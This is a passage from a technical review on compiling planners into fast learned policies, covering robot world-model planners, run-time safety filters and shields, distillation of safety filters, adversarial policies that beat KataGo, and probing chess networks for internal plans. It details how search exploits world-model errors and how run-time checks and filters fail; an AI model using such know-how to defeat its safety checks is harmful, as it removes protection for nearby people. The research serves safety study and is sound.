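*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) removes the most planning at run time. Its network, GC-IDM, takes the current latent state, the goal's latent state and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action in one pass. It uses the world model only to encode images, not to make predictions. In the same setting, CEM makes 45,000 predictions for each plan, and GC-IDM reduces the computation per decision by a factor of 100 to 130.

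GC-IDM also succeeded more often than CEM in most tests. Across 200 trials per task, it reached the goal in 99.7 per cent of runs with a two-jointed arm, against 70.3 per cent for CEM. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the two were nearly equal, at 84.2 and 82.5 per cent. Some of GC-IDM's advantage probably came from more frequent feedback, because it observed the scene after every action, while CEM carried out 25 actions between observations. GC-IDM also learned from recorded demonstrations rather than from the planner.

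WARP-JEPA keeps more of the planner. At each level of the hierarchy, a network proposes 16 or 32 plans, the world model predicts where each one leads, and the agent follows the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Training rewards the network for proposals with a low predicted cost, while keeping at least one close to what the demonstrator did. In the default version, the top-level network proposes one stride, receives the world model's prediction of the resulting state, and then proposes the next. The world model has therefore already simulated each plan by the time it is complete, so choosing among 32 plans takes 0.13 milliseconds instead of about 30.

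On the long tasks, WARP-JEPA ran 9.6 to 18.8 times faster than direct search. With a two-level hierarchy, its success rate rose from 40.8 to 64.7 per cent on Push-T and from 45.3 to 78.7 per cent in a maze. But a better planner could not make up for a bad world model. With four levels on Push-T, the top level's strides were too long to capture the contact between agent and block, and every method failed in nearly every run.

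*LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the world model to choose among proposals. One network generates 64 paths through latent space from the start to the goal, and another works out the actions for each path. The world model then simulates those actions, because a path that looks smooth may be impossible to follow. This was 4.5 to 14.4 times faster than CEM. Huang and colleagues also tested carrying out the first path without simulation, a rare direct measurement of how much the world model's final check helps. Without it, success fell from 87.5 to 77.0 per cent with the two-jointed arm and from 96.5 to 94.0 per cent on Push-T, but hardly changed on two easier tasks.

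Fast-JEPA uses a network to build one plan, with the world model predicting the state after each part, and then runs a small CEM search near that plan for a better one. Over four standard tasks, it succeeded in 96.5 per cent of runs and took about 11 milliseconds per plan. In a separate comparison, success was 93.8 per cent without the final search and 68.2 per cent when the search started without the network's plan.

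*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with learned corrections. The network drafts a plan, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the network revises the plan using those states and their distances from the goal. It does this three times, which takes 20 predictions in all. LePlanner ran 3 to 49 times faster than CEM and succeeded in all 50 runs of two tasks. Its headline success rate of 98 per cent on Push-T comes from the best two of eleven random selections of test tasks, and the average over all eleven was 94.5 per cent.

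| System | What the network learns from | The world model's role at run time | Can a high predicted cost stop a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC-IDM | recorded actions | encodes images only | no |
| LePlanner | predicted distance to the goal | predicts the outcome of each draft | no, the agent always uses the last draft |
| LeFlow | recorded paths and actions | simulates and ranks 64 plans | only if another plan scores better |
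| WARP-JEPA | predicted cost and recorded actions | simulates and ranks 16 or 32 plans per level | only if another plan scores better |
| Fast-JEPA | recorded actions | scores the network's plan and those near it | only if another plan scores better |

None of the five trains its network to copy the planner's output, which is what LeCun's compile step does. They show that a network can replace much or all of the search, but they don't measure how closely it would imitate a particular planner.

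None of the five includes a guardrail term in its planning objective either. Each planner minimises only the distance between the predicted state and a goal or subgoal, except that WARP-JEPA adds a small term to keep its lowest level in line with the level above. LePlanner penalises actions unlike those in the recorded data, but only during training, and the penalty measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. The planner in *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, also minimises only distance to the goal. These experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about what happens to a guardrail when a network replaces the search.

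Adding a guardrail to WARP-JEPA, LeFlow or Fast-JEPA would take some work, because a guardrail has to apply to every state the robot passes through and these planners score only the state at the end of a plan. WARP-JEPA and LeFlow already predict the states in between, so they would only have to score them. Fast-JEPA saves time by predicting the end of a plan directly. When Zhang and colleagues made it predict each step in turn, planning time rose from 10.8 to 20.5 milliseconds, which gives a rough idea of how much planning time a guardrail would add to Fast-JEPA.

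Safe routes are often detours, and planners that measure distance to a goal handle detours badly. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), a real robot had to move a cup before it could open a drawer. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 3 of 20 trials, while a planner that had learned which subgoals it could reach succeeded in 12. A guardrail that sends the robot on a detour around a person would have to overcome the same tendency to go straight for the goal.

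### When search finds the world model's mistakes

Li and colleagues compared direct search with their learned proposals on two-level Push-T. They measured the predicted cost on 192 recorded situations and the success rate on 150 separate tasks:

| Source of the top-level plan | Median predicted cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's recorded actions | 215.0 | not applicable |
| Direct search by gradients | 16.9 | 42.0% |
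| Best of 32 random plans | 275.0 | 0% |
| One proposal from the network | 278.9 | 18.7% |
| Best of 8 proposals | 130.2 | 42.0% |
| Best of 32 proposals | 73.7 | 48.0% |

Search found plans with less than a quarter of the predicted cost of the network's best proposals, yet it succeeded slightly less often. The difference was six percentage points, or nine tasks out of 150, and Li and colleagues do not treat it as significant. But if predicted cost were a reliable guide, search should have succeeded far more often than the network. The demonstrator's actions are stronger evidence against relying on predicted cost, because they came from expert runs and the world model still gave them a cost almost 13 times higher than the plans that search found.

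The likely explanation is the weakness Byrnes described, that search tends to find plans whose cost the model underestimates. The searched plans also differed from the demonstrator's actions more than three times as much as the network's plans did, which took them into situations where the world model had little data. Longer search brought the predicted cost down to 2.5. When Li and colleagues used five steps of search to improve the network's proposals, the predicted cost fell from 73.7 to 23.2. The success rate rose from 48 to 52 per cent on the first set of tasks but fell from 53.5 to 49.5 per cent on a second set of 200.

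Predicted cost was still useful for choosing among the network's proposals. The agent succeeded in 18.7 per cent of tasks with one proposal and 48 per cent with 32 to choose from. These proposals all resembled demonstrators' actions, so the world model was comparing plans like those it was trained on. The best of 32 random plans had almost the same predicted cost as a single proposal from the network, but it never succeeded. The same predicted cost can therefore correspond to different success rates, depending on how the plan was generated.

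If engineers added a guardrail to such a planner, search would lower the predicted penalty in the same way, sometimes by finding a safe route and sometimes one that the world model wrongly predicts to be safe. A low guardrail penalty is therefore weaker evidence of safety after a long search than after a choice among a few familiar plans. This favours compiling, as long as the world model still checks the result and the network learned from plans that were actually safe. A network trained only to lower the predicted cost could learn the same mistakes as the search. When Li and colleagues left the demonstrator's actions out of training, the proposals strayed much further from those actions, while the predicted cost stayed about the same.

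Frequent replanning does not always correct such mistakes. In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) studied JEPA planners on block-pushing tasks. In 12 of 15 settings, at least 96 per cent of the failures were stalls, in which the block stayed where it was while the world model kept predicting progress. The planner started each search from its previous plan and, because the scene had not changed, found nearly the same plan again. Switching to CEM, which samples new plans, made the agent move around, but in most failures the block still did not move. The fault lay mainly in the world model, which overrated staying in place in 98 per cent of the stalls they examined with the T-shaped block. A stalled block is harmless, but the same kind of error could send a robot repeatedly towards a person if its world model kept predicting that the person would step aside.

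One remedy is to correct the world model while the robot is working. After each short burst of actions, AdaJEPA compares the predicted state with the observed one and adjusts the model's last layers with one training step. This nearly doubled the success rate with blocks of unfamiliar shapes. A planner benefits from the correction at its next decision, and so would WARP-JEPA or LeFlow, since they use the world model to rank their proposals. GC-IDM makes no predictions, so it would not benefit from better ones, and a change to the encoder would give it latent states that it never saw in training. However, correcting the world model during use also means that the robot no longer runs the model that the engineers tested.

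### Checking each action before the robot carries it out

GC-IDM and LePlanner cannot reject a bad plan, so engineers who want to use such networks near people need to add a safeguard that can, such as a run-time check. The check tests the policy's action and replaces or corrects it if necessary. Developers of driverless cars put a comparable validation layer after their trained planners.

Model predictive shielding uses a backup policy, such as braking to a stop. Before the robot takes an action, the shield simulates that action followed by the backup policy. If the robot ends up safe in the simulation, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it switches to the backup policy immediately.

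Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and is 50 cm from a person. The compiled policy proposes a speed of 1.2 metres per second. After a tenth of a second at that speed, the robot would be 38 cm away and need 36 cm to stop, so the shield allows the action. The policy then proposes the same speed again, which would leave only 26 cm, so the shield rejects the action and brakes. The robot stops 2 cm short of the person because the shield had checked one step earlier that it would still have room to stop. If a wet floor reduces braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 48 cm to stop and hits the person. The shield follows its rule correctly in both cases, but on the wet floor its model overestimates how well the robot can brake.

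BarrierNet puts the check inside the network. Its last layer looks for the action closest to the one the earlier layers propose, among all actions that satisfy a safety condition. The condition uses a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. For the robot, h could be the distance to the person minus a safety margin. The layer requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

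so the robot must slow down as it approaches the margin. If α is 1 per second, a robot that is 50 cm outside the margin may approach at up to 50 cm per second, and one that is 10 cm outside at up to 10 cm per second. Engineers train the whole network with this layer in place, so the earlier layers learn to work with the correction. The network can also learn which value of α suits each situation.

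Henrik Hose and colleagues designed safety-augmented networks to replace a model-predictive controller. Like the planner, the network outputs a complete sequence of actions. The controller simulates the sequence once and accepts it if it satisfies every constraint, ends in a region where a simple controller can keep the system safe, and scores no worse than a fallback plan on the planner's objective. Otherwise, the system follows the fallback, which is the remainder of the last accepted plan plus one step of the simple controller.

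Safety-augmented networks nearly restore the planner's guarantee. They enforce a hard constraint at every step of the plan, and unlike certificates obtained before deployment, their guarantee needs no bound on the network's imitation error. Each decision requires one simulation, which takes much less computation than a search. The guarantee still requires a safe initial plan and a model that is accurate or whose errors stay within a limit that the constraints allow for.

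A run-time check can also make a policy fail by moving the robot into states outside its training data. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compares two checks on diffusion policies, which generate whole stretches of movement. A filter based on barrier functions pushed the robot aside when a person came near, and the policy often failed to recover from the new position. The other check only slowed the robot along the policy's planned path, which works only where slowing down is safe. In simulation, its success rate was 51 per cent higher than the barrier filter's. On the real robot, the policies succeeded about 80 per cent of the time with or without the slowing check.

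### Training with a filter and then removing it

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) tested whether a policy trained with a safety filter can learn to behave safely by itself, so that engineers could then leave the filter out. The experiments used teams of simulated robots that cross an arena full of obstacles. Throughout training, a central filter based on barrier functions corrected the actions of all the robots together. One policy, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, had a collision in 98.3 per cent of episodes when it ran without the filter.

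The policy had learned to depend on the filter. When the robot is 10 cm outside the margin, it may approach at no more than 10 cm per second. If the policy proposes 20, 50 or 120 cm per second, the filter reduces the speed to 10, and the reward is the same. SAC therefore gets no training signal that favors safe proposals, and it may even overestimate the value of fast ones. The filter also prevented near-collisions during training, so the policy had no examples of recovering from one.

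Gadipudi and colleagues made two changes. First, they replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from the actions that the robots carried out after correction. Second, they generated artificial states in which robots were close to obstacles, walls or one another and moving towards them. They ran the filter on these states and trained the policy to copy its outputs. This distils the safety filter into the policy, with extra examples where the constraint matters. The robots never had to enter those states during training, whereas DAgger has to let the learner choose actions while it collects data.

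They then tested each combination without the filter, over 300 episodes per entry:

| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and distilled filter | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL and distilled filter | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distilled filter only | 0% | 2.0% |

The collision percentages count episodes with at least one collision. Learning from the corrected actions removed most of the collisions on familiar tasks but did not help in crowds, which were absent from the training data. Distilling the filter at dangerous states helped in both cases. With 16 robots, the policy that learned only from the filter was the safest but reached fewer goals, 92.6 per cent against 99.6 per cent for IQL with the distilled filter. Training with the reward helped the robots reach more goals but made them somewhat less safe.

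Across six training settings, the policies that combined IQL with the distilled filter and sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. This puts the average collision rate below about 0.17 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For any single setting, with 300 episodes, the limit is 1 per cent. A version that saw the whole arena collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes in the most crowded setting, because it cut through narrow gaps where the other version waited. Gadipudi and colleagues also flew small drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without touching anything.

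CBF-RL, an earlier method, instead penalises unsafe proposals in the policy's reward so that the policy can later run without its filter. In the same simulated arena, it did nearly as well with one robot. With three robots that had momentum, it collided in 23 to 67 per cent of episodes. It also reached few goals when there were four obstacles, because every route passed close to something the reward penalised it for approaching.

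Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why small errors need not add up. Suppose the policy breaks the barrier condition by at most ν, so that h may shrink faster than allowed by that amount. Then a robot that starts in the safe region always satisfies

h ≥ −ν/α

With α = 1 per second and ν = 5 cm per second, the robot may enter the margin by up to 5 cm, so a 10 cm margin prevents a collision. Unlike the general bounds on imitation error, this bound does not grow with the length of the task, because the condition pushes the robot back out more strongly the further it intrudes.

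This guarantee depends on a limit that holds in every state the robots visit, while training measures an average. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore derive a second bound from the average, on the assumption that the robots visit no region more than C times as often as the training states cover it. At any one step, the chance of a collision with a particular obstacle is at most

C × (average of ν²) / (αρ)²

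where ρ is the width of the margin. If C is 2, the typical violation is 1 cm per second and αρ is 10 cm per second, this gives 2 × 1/100, or 2 per cent. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 100 times as large, and so useless unless the violations are much smaller. Both bounds also assume robots that can change speed instantly. For robots with momentum, including the three-robot and 16-robot teams in the table, the corresponding bound can use up most of the margin, and Gadipudi and colleagues rely on the measured collision rates instead.

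The filter takes 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 for twenty, while each robot's policy takes 0.6 milliseconds regardless of team size. For three robots, saving time is little reason to remove the filter. A better reason is that a central filter needs every robot's position and proposed action, so it depends on constant communication.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues for keeping the filter. The robot trains and runs with the same filter, and its policy learns to choose actions that the filter rarely has to override. This avoids the mismatch that made the SAC policy fail. But a policy that has learned to rely on its filter may be dangerous, as the SAC policy was, if someone later switches the filter off to save time.

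Engineers can at least discourage this dependence. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), the training method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects an action. The penalty grows with the size of the correction, so proposals of 20 and 120 cm per second no longer earn the same reward. In experiments with a real drone on a figure-of-eight course, policies trained in the ordinary way violated constraints in 14 to 48 per cent of training steps, depending on the settings. With the filter and its associated changes, they did so in 3 to 12 per cent. The filter added about 2 milliseconds to steps that otherwise took 14. The violation rates were measured during training, so they don't show how the drone would behave without the filter afterwards.

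### What a check has to trust

| Check | Work added to each decision | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | simulating one action and then the backup policy | a model of the dynamics and a backup policy that works |
| BarrierNet | solving a small optimisation problem | equations of motion and accurate distances |
| Safety-augmented network | simulating one complete plan | a model of the dynamics and a safe region for the end of the plan |
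| Central filter for robot teams | 0.3 ms for 3 robots, 16.9 ms for 20 | every robot's state and proposed action |
| Predictive filter on a drone | about 2 ms | a model of the drone's flight |

As with certificates, engineers can supply what a run-time check needs more easily in a factory than for an agent with a learned world model, whose check may fail in the same unfamiliar situations as its policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two filters during training. One simulated what would happen next and let no violations through. The other used a trained network to judge whether a state was safe, which is faster than simulation, but the network was sometimes wrong and let through some of the violations it was meant to prevent.

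A poor run-time check can make a policy less safe than it would be with no check. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) reports tests of a policy for transporting soft objects. Without a filter, 57.8 per cent of runs were safe. With a filter that had learned its model in advance and then stayed fixed, 18.2 per cent were safe. With a filter that kept adjusting its model to the current policy and surroundings, 80.2 per cent were safe. A second task showed the same pattern, with 45.5 per cent of runs safe without a filter, 27.3 per cent with the fixed one and 63.6 per cent with the adjusting one.

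A run-time check can leave many runs unsafe even when it predicts outcomes with an exact simulator. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tests a filter that uses such a simulator to look ahead and can override large robot policies that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. The share of safe runs rose in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination it rose from 70.5 to 94.0 per cent, but in another it rose from 40.4 to 63.4 per cent, which left more than a third of the runs unsafe. Predicting that an action is dangerous is not enough, because the robot also needs a better action, and there may be none within reach by the time the filter predicts the harm.

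The Push-T results suggest that a learned world model may still work better as a check than as the target of a search, because a search through thousands of plans can select the one the model misjudges most. An agent loses this benefit if it keeps generating new plans from the policy until one passes. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 1 in 100 dangerous plans, independently each time. If the policy produces 50 dangerous plans in a row, the chance that the check accepts at least one is about 40 per cent. Limiting the agent to two or three attempts before it falls back on a known safe action keeps that chance at 2 or 3 per cent.

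## Experiments on game-playing networks: strength, exploits and internal planning

In board games, a program that knows the rules can compute exactly which position follows each move, so a planner's bad choices must come from its search or its evaluation of positions. Researchers can also run the same network with and without search over thousands of games, which makes games the best-measured example of distilling a planner into a fast policy. These experiments cannot test whether a guardrail survives distillation, because the only objective in chess or Go is to win.

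### How AlphaZero compiles its search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero plays Go, and its successor AlphaZero also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi. Each uses a network with two outputs. The policy output gives every legal move a probability, and the value output estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both to choose a move, and training teaches the network to predict what the search chose.

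1. From the current position, the program follows a path of moves into the tree of possible games. At each position it takes the move with the highest score Q + cP√N/(1 + n). Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant.
2. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. This completes one visit.
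3. After hundreds or thousands of visits, the program plays a move that received many of them.
4. Training moves the policy towards π(a), the share of visits that each move received, by minimising −Σ π(a) log P(a). It moves the value towards the actual result of the game.
5. The improved network guides the next search.

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 60 per cent to a quiet move and 5 per cent to a sacrifice. A search of 800 visits finds that the sacrifice wins and spends 700 visits on it, so the training target for the sacrifice is 87.5 per cent. After training moves the network towards that figure, the next search tries the sacrifice almost immediately and has more visits left for the moves that follow it.

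*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo Zero, describes this cycle, which begins from random play. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) developed the same idea for the board game Hex under the name expert iteration. It treats the search as a slow expert and the network as a fast apprentice, and compares them to the two kinds of human thinking that LeCun later used to name his modes. The two make up for each other's weaknesses. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search finds a strong move in one position but learns nothing that carries over to others, while a network can generalise.

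However, the search depends on the network it is used to train. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) proves that the visit shares approximate the solution to an optimisation problem that rewards high value but penalises departures from the network's probabilities. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, a short search may never try it, and the training target will then also give it too little probability.

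AlphaZero's training target also contains more information than the single action that LeCun's network copies, because each move's share of search visits shows whether the second-best move was nearly as good as the best or much worse.

### How much strength the network loses without search

AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, according to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017). *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites a rating of 3,055 for the program's network alone, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an early version of AlphaGo that beat a professional player. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91 per cent. The gap of 2,130 points implies that the network, which plays at about a professional level, would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, whose search trained it.

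Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured the loss in chess. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, score every legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million games between human players. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion scores would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the score from the position and the move. The largest network has 270 million parameters. The program plays the legal move that the network scores highest, without examining any replies.

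They also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, with 400 visits per move and with the policy output alone:

| Network and its planner | Elo, network alone | Elo, planner | Network's expected score against the planner | Puzzles solved, network and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 | 2% | 56.1% and 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 4% | 88.6% and 99.6% |
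| Transformer trained on Stockfish | 2,299 | 2,711 | 9% | 95.4% and 99.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive. Within each row the loss is large, though much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's. The transformer is also much faster, taking 57 milliseconds per move compared with about 1.5 seconds for Stockfish as Ruoss and colleagues used it.

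Memorisation cannot explain the transformer's results, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. The remaining gap between it and the planner may be hard to close, because making the network deeper helped only up to about 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation is still out of reach.

They also varied what the network learns from the planner. With 40 million examples each, a network that learned only Stockfish's best move finished about 250 Elo points below networks that learned Stockfish's scores, probably because the best move alone omits everything the planner computed about the alternatives. LeCun's formula omits the same information, so an agent that follows it literally would probably lose more than the table suggests.

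The choice of training positions mattered even more for puzzles. Real games often repeat the same openings, so Ruoss and colleagues had removed duplicate positions. When they restored the natural frequencies, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 per cent. A robot that records its planner's decisions during routine operation would collect similarly repetitive data.

### Positions in which play without search fails

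On the website Lichess, the 270-million-parameter transformer earned a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Part of the difference may come from the separate pools of players, or from humans resigning lost games that a program would keep playing. Chess masters who reviewed the games found another cause in the network's aggressive style. It often gives up pieces for an attack, which works well against people, but in most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game its bishop captured a pawn on the edge of the board, and the opponent then won the bishop with a simple pawn move. A search two or three moves deep would have found this reply.

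The network can also fail in positions that are almost won. It may rate five different moves at over 99 per cent, and since it has no record of its previous choice, it can start one winning plan, switch to another and make no progress. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had the program play Stockfish's preferred move when the top five moves all score above 99 per cent and Stockfish agrees, so the published ratings include a little help from a planner.

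The network is also weaker in unfamiliar positions. The rating of a 9-million-parameter version dropped from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions but hardly changes the rules for moving them.

A program can earn a high rating without playing correctly, even when it searches. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reviews evidence that AlphaZero-style agents can become champions without mastering a game. In Nim, for example, perfect play depends on a pattern across all the piles, and self-play rarely reveals that pattern. The paper also cites a finding that agents get too little training on critical positions deep in the game when every game begins from the starting position.

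### An exploit that survives heavy search

Ordinary games seldom reach the positions in which a strong program fails badly, so Wang and colleagues trained opponents to find them. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains its policy to mimic its own tree search. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict the replies to its moves.

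The first attacker exploited the way the game ends. Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo was using, a player's territory doesn't count if stray enemy stones are still in it. KataGo, playing without search, passed while such stones remained, and the attacker then passed too and won. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games. The attack stopped working when KataGo used 32 visits of search per move.

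Wang and colleagues also blocked the trick with a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games, but another attacker learned to exploit this rule by setting up positions where the only good choice is to pass.

A second attacker, trained against the protected version, found a deeper flaw. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as any amateur would. It fails to do so, and typically predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

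In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, training new attackers against each:

- **Training on known attacks.** KataGo's developers began a small share of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way.
- **Repeated rounds.** An attacker and KataGo took turns to train against each other, nine times each.
- **A different network.** A transformer replaced the usual convolutional network, which might have been too focused on local patterns to recognise a large ring.

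| KataGo version and attack | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ring | none | 100% |
| Original, ring | 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| Original, ring | 1 million visits | 82% |
| Original, ring | 10 million visits | 72% |
| Trained on known attacks, new ring | 4,096 visits | 75% |
| Trained on known attacks, new ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds, new ring | 4,096 visits | 59% |
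| Nine rounds, new ring | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Transformer, new ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 128 visits or more. Searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The figures for 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each. Wang and colleagues cite similar work on a copy of AlphaZero, in which an attacker won 90 per cent of games when the copy played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits.

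Each defence worked against the attacks used to train it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat the previous attackers in more than 95 per cent of games with a modest search. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for that defence, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. Its win rate fell to 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so search and training together can stop some attacks that neither stops alone. The final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues mention that a network by Wu and colleagues, which combines both architectures, resists ring positions better but not fully. No later defence appears to have removed the weakness.

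### What search can and cannot repair

Running the planner should remove errors that come only from the compiled policy. It removed the passing trick with little search, because the bad result of a pass comes immediately. The ring attack persists because the search relies on the same network to suggest moves and to judge the positions where it stops looking. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more search in ten positions where it had thrown away a win. It chose wrongly in all ten at 1,600 visits and correctly in eight at 500,000. They then took one position from each of five games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move. It still chose wrongly in all five after a billion visits.

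Attackers trained against deeper search also learned to set traps that took more moves to play out. KataGo's decisive mistake came about 6.4 moves before the capture when it used little search, and about 8.4 moves before when it used 10 million visits. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations, so the attacker can add depth more easily than the planner can search it.

LeCun's planner would have the same difficulty with dangers beyond its horizon, where it relies on the critic. Replacing the compiled policy with the planner would correct mistakes whose consequences fall within the horizon, if the world model predicts those consequences correctly, but it would help much less with dangers that the critic also misjudges. For the same reason, a run-time check is more useful if it shares no network or training data with the policy, for instance because it uses a separate distance sensor.

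A robot in a kitchen rarely faces an opponent who has trained for weeks to defeat it, so the adversary's 72 per cent win rate against KataGo is a poor guide to how often the robot would fail. The result is more relevant to testing. KataGo's network had trained on about 57 million games against itself, and players had used the program since 2019, apparently without anyone publishing the flaw. Testers who sampled normal games at random would have certified it as nearly unbeatable. People who can gain by misleading a machine may also find such a flaw by experiment, and others can then copy them.

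### Reading plans inside a network

The other part of the safety claim concerns whether a compiled policy is as opaque as any other network. Researchers test this mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read some fact from the network's internal numbers, such as whether the king is in danger. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by changing those numbers and checking whether the output changes.

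Early probes looked for concepts familiar to human players. McGrath and colleagues applied such probes to every layer of AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game, at many stages of training (recounted in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, 2026). The advantage of having both bishops, for instance, showed up most clearly late in training, in the middle and later layers. Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts new to human players and taught some to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that illustrate them.

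Unlike these concepts, which describe a position, a plan describes what happens next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) looked for plans in Leela's policy network. This network learned from a tree search, so it is close to a compiled policy in LeCun's sense. The researchers selected puzzles with one clearly best line of play and examined the third move of that line, which the player makes after the opponent's reply. They found three kinds of evidence of look-ahead.

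Researchers changed a piece on the board so that the best move changed, and ran the network on both boards. They then copied the internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original run. Copying the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. They also found a connection that carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. Cutting it made the network much less likely to choose the right move. Finally, a probe could read the third move from the network's internal numbers, reaching 90 per cent accuracy in a later replication.

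The paper examined only one line of play in selected tactical positions. It did not test whether the network compares alternatives or describe the algorithm the network uses. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers several lines. How far the network looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

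### The right plan and the wrong move

A network may contain a correct plan but not act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection rules. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles lead to checkmate.

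The network still looked ahead in these positions. The probe read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, and cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found still made the right move less likely. But later layers overrode the result. They increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, while 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the internal numbers to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

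They then tested whether the training target had caused the errors. When they ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. The search would therefore have produced the right target, but these positions probably never came up in training. The network had instead learned to play cautiously, which suits most games but was wrong in these positions.

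This is a measured example of a danger that applies to any guardrail that is rarely needed. A robot running a distilled policy might compute that a person is standing on the fast route and still take that route, because it learned to do so in thousands of empty rooms. An engineer who found the person, and even the detour, represented inside the network could wrongly conclude that the robot would take the detour.

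A check that takes little compute would catch most of Leela's errors of this kind. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. A little search therefore helps a lot with these puzzles, but it helps little against the Go exploit, where the value output was wrong as well as the policy. With enough search, the full engine also solves the forgotten puzzles, but it needs more search than it would if its move suggestions came from the second-to-last layer.

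### Plans in Sokoban networks

The most detailed account of a plan inside a network comes from studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get one permanently stuck. The networks learned by trial and error, without a planner to copy, so the studies show that a network can develop planning by itself but give only indirect evidence about what distillation produces.

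*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) combined probes with interventions on a network that processes each position several times before it moves. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists the features of this kind of planning: a probe that looks at one location at a time can decode the future moves there, and the network extends partial plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, develops several plans at once, and revises routes that turn out to be blocked or inferior.

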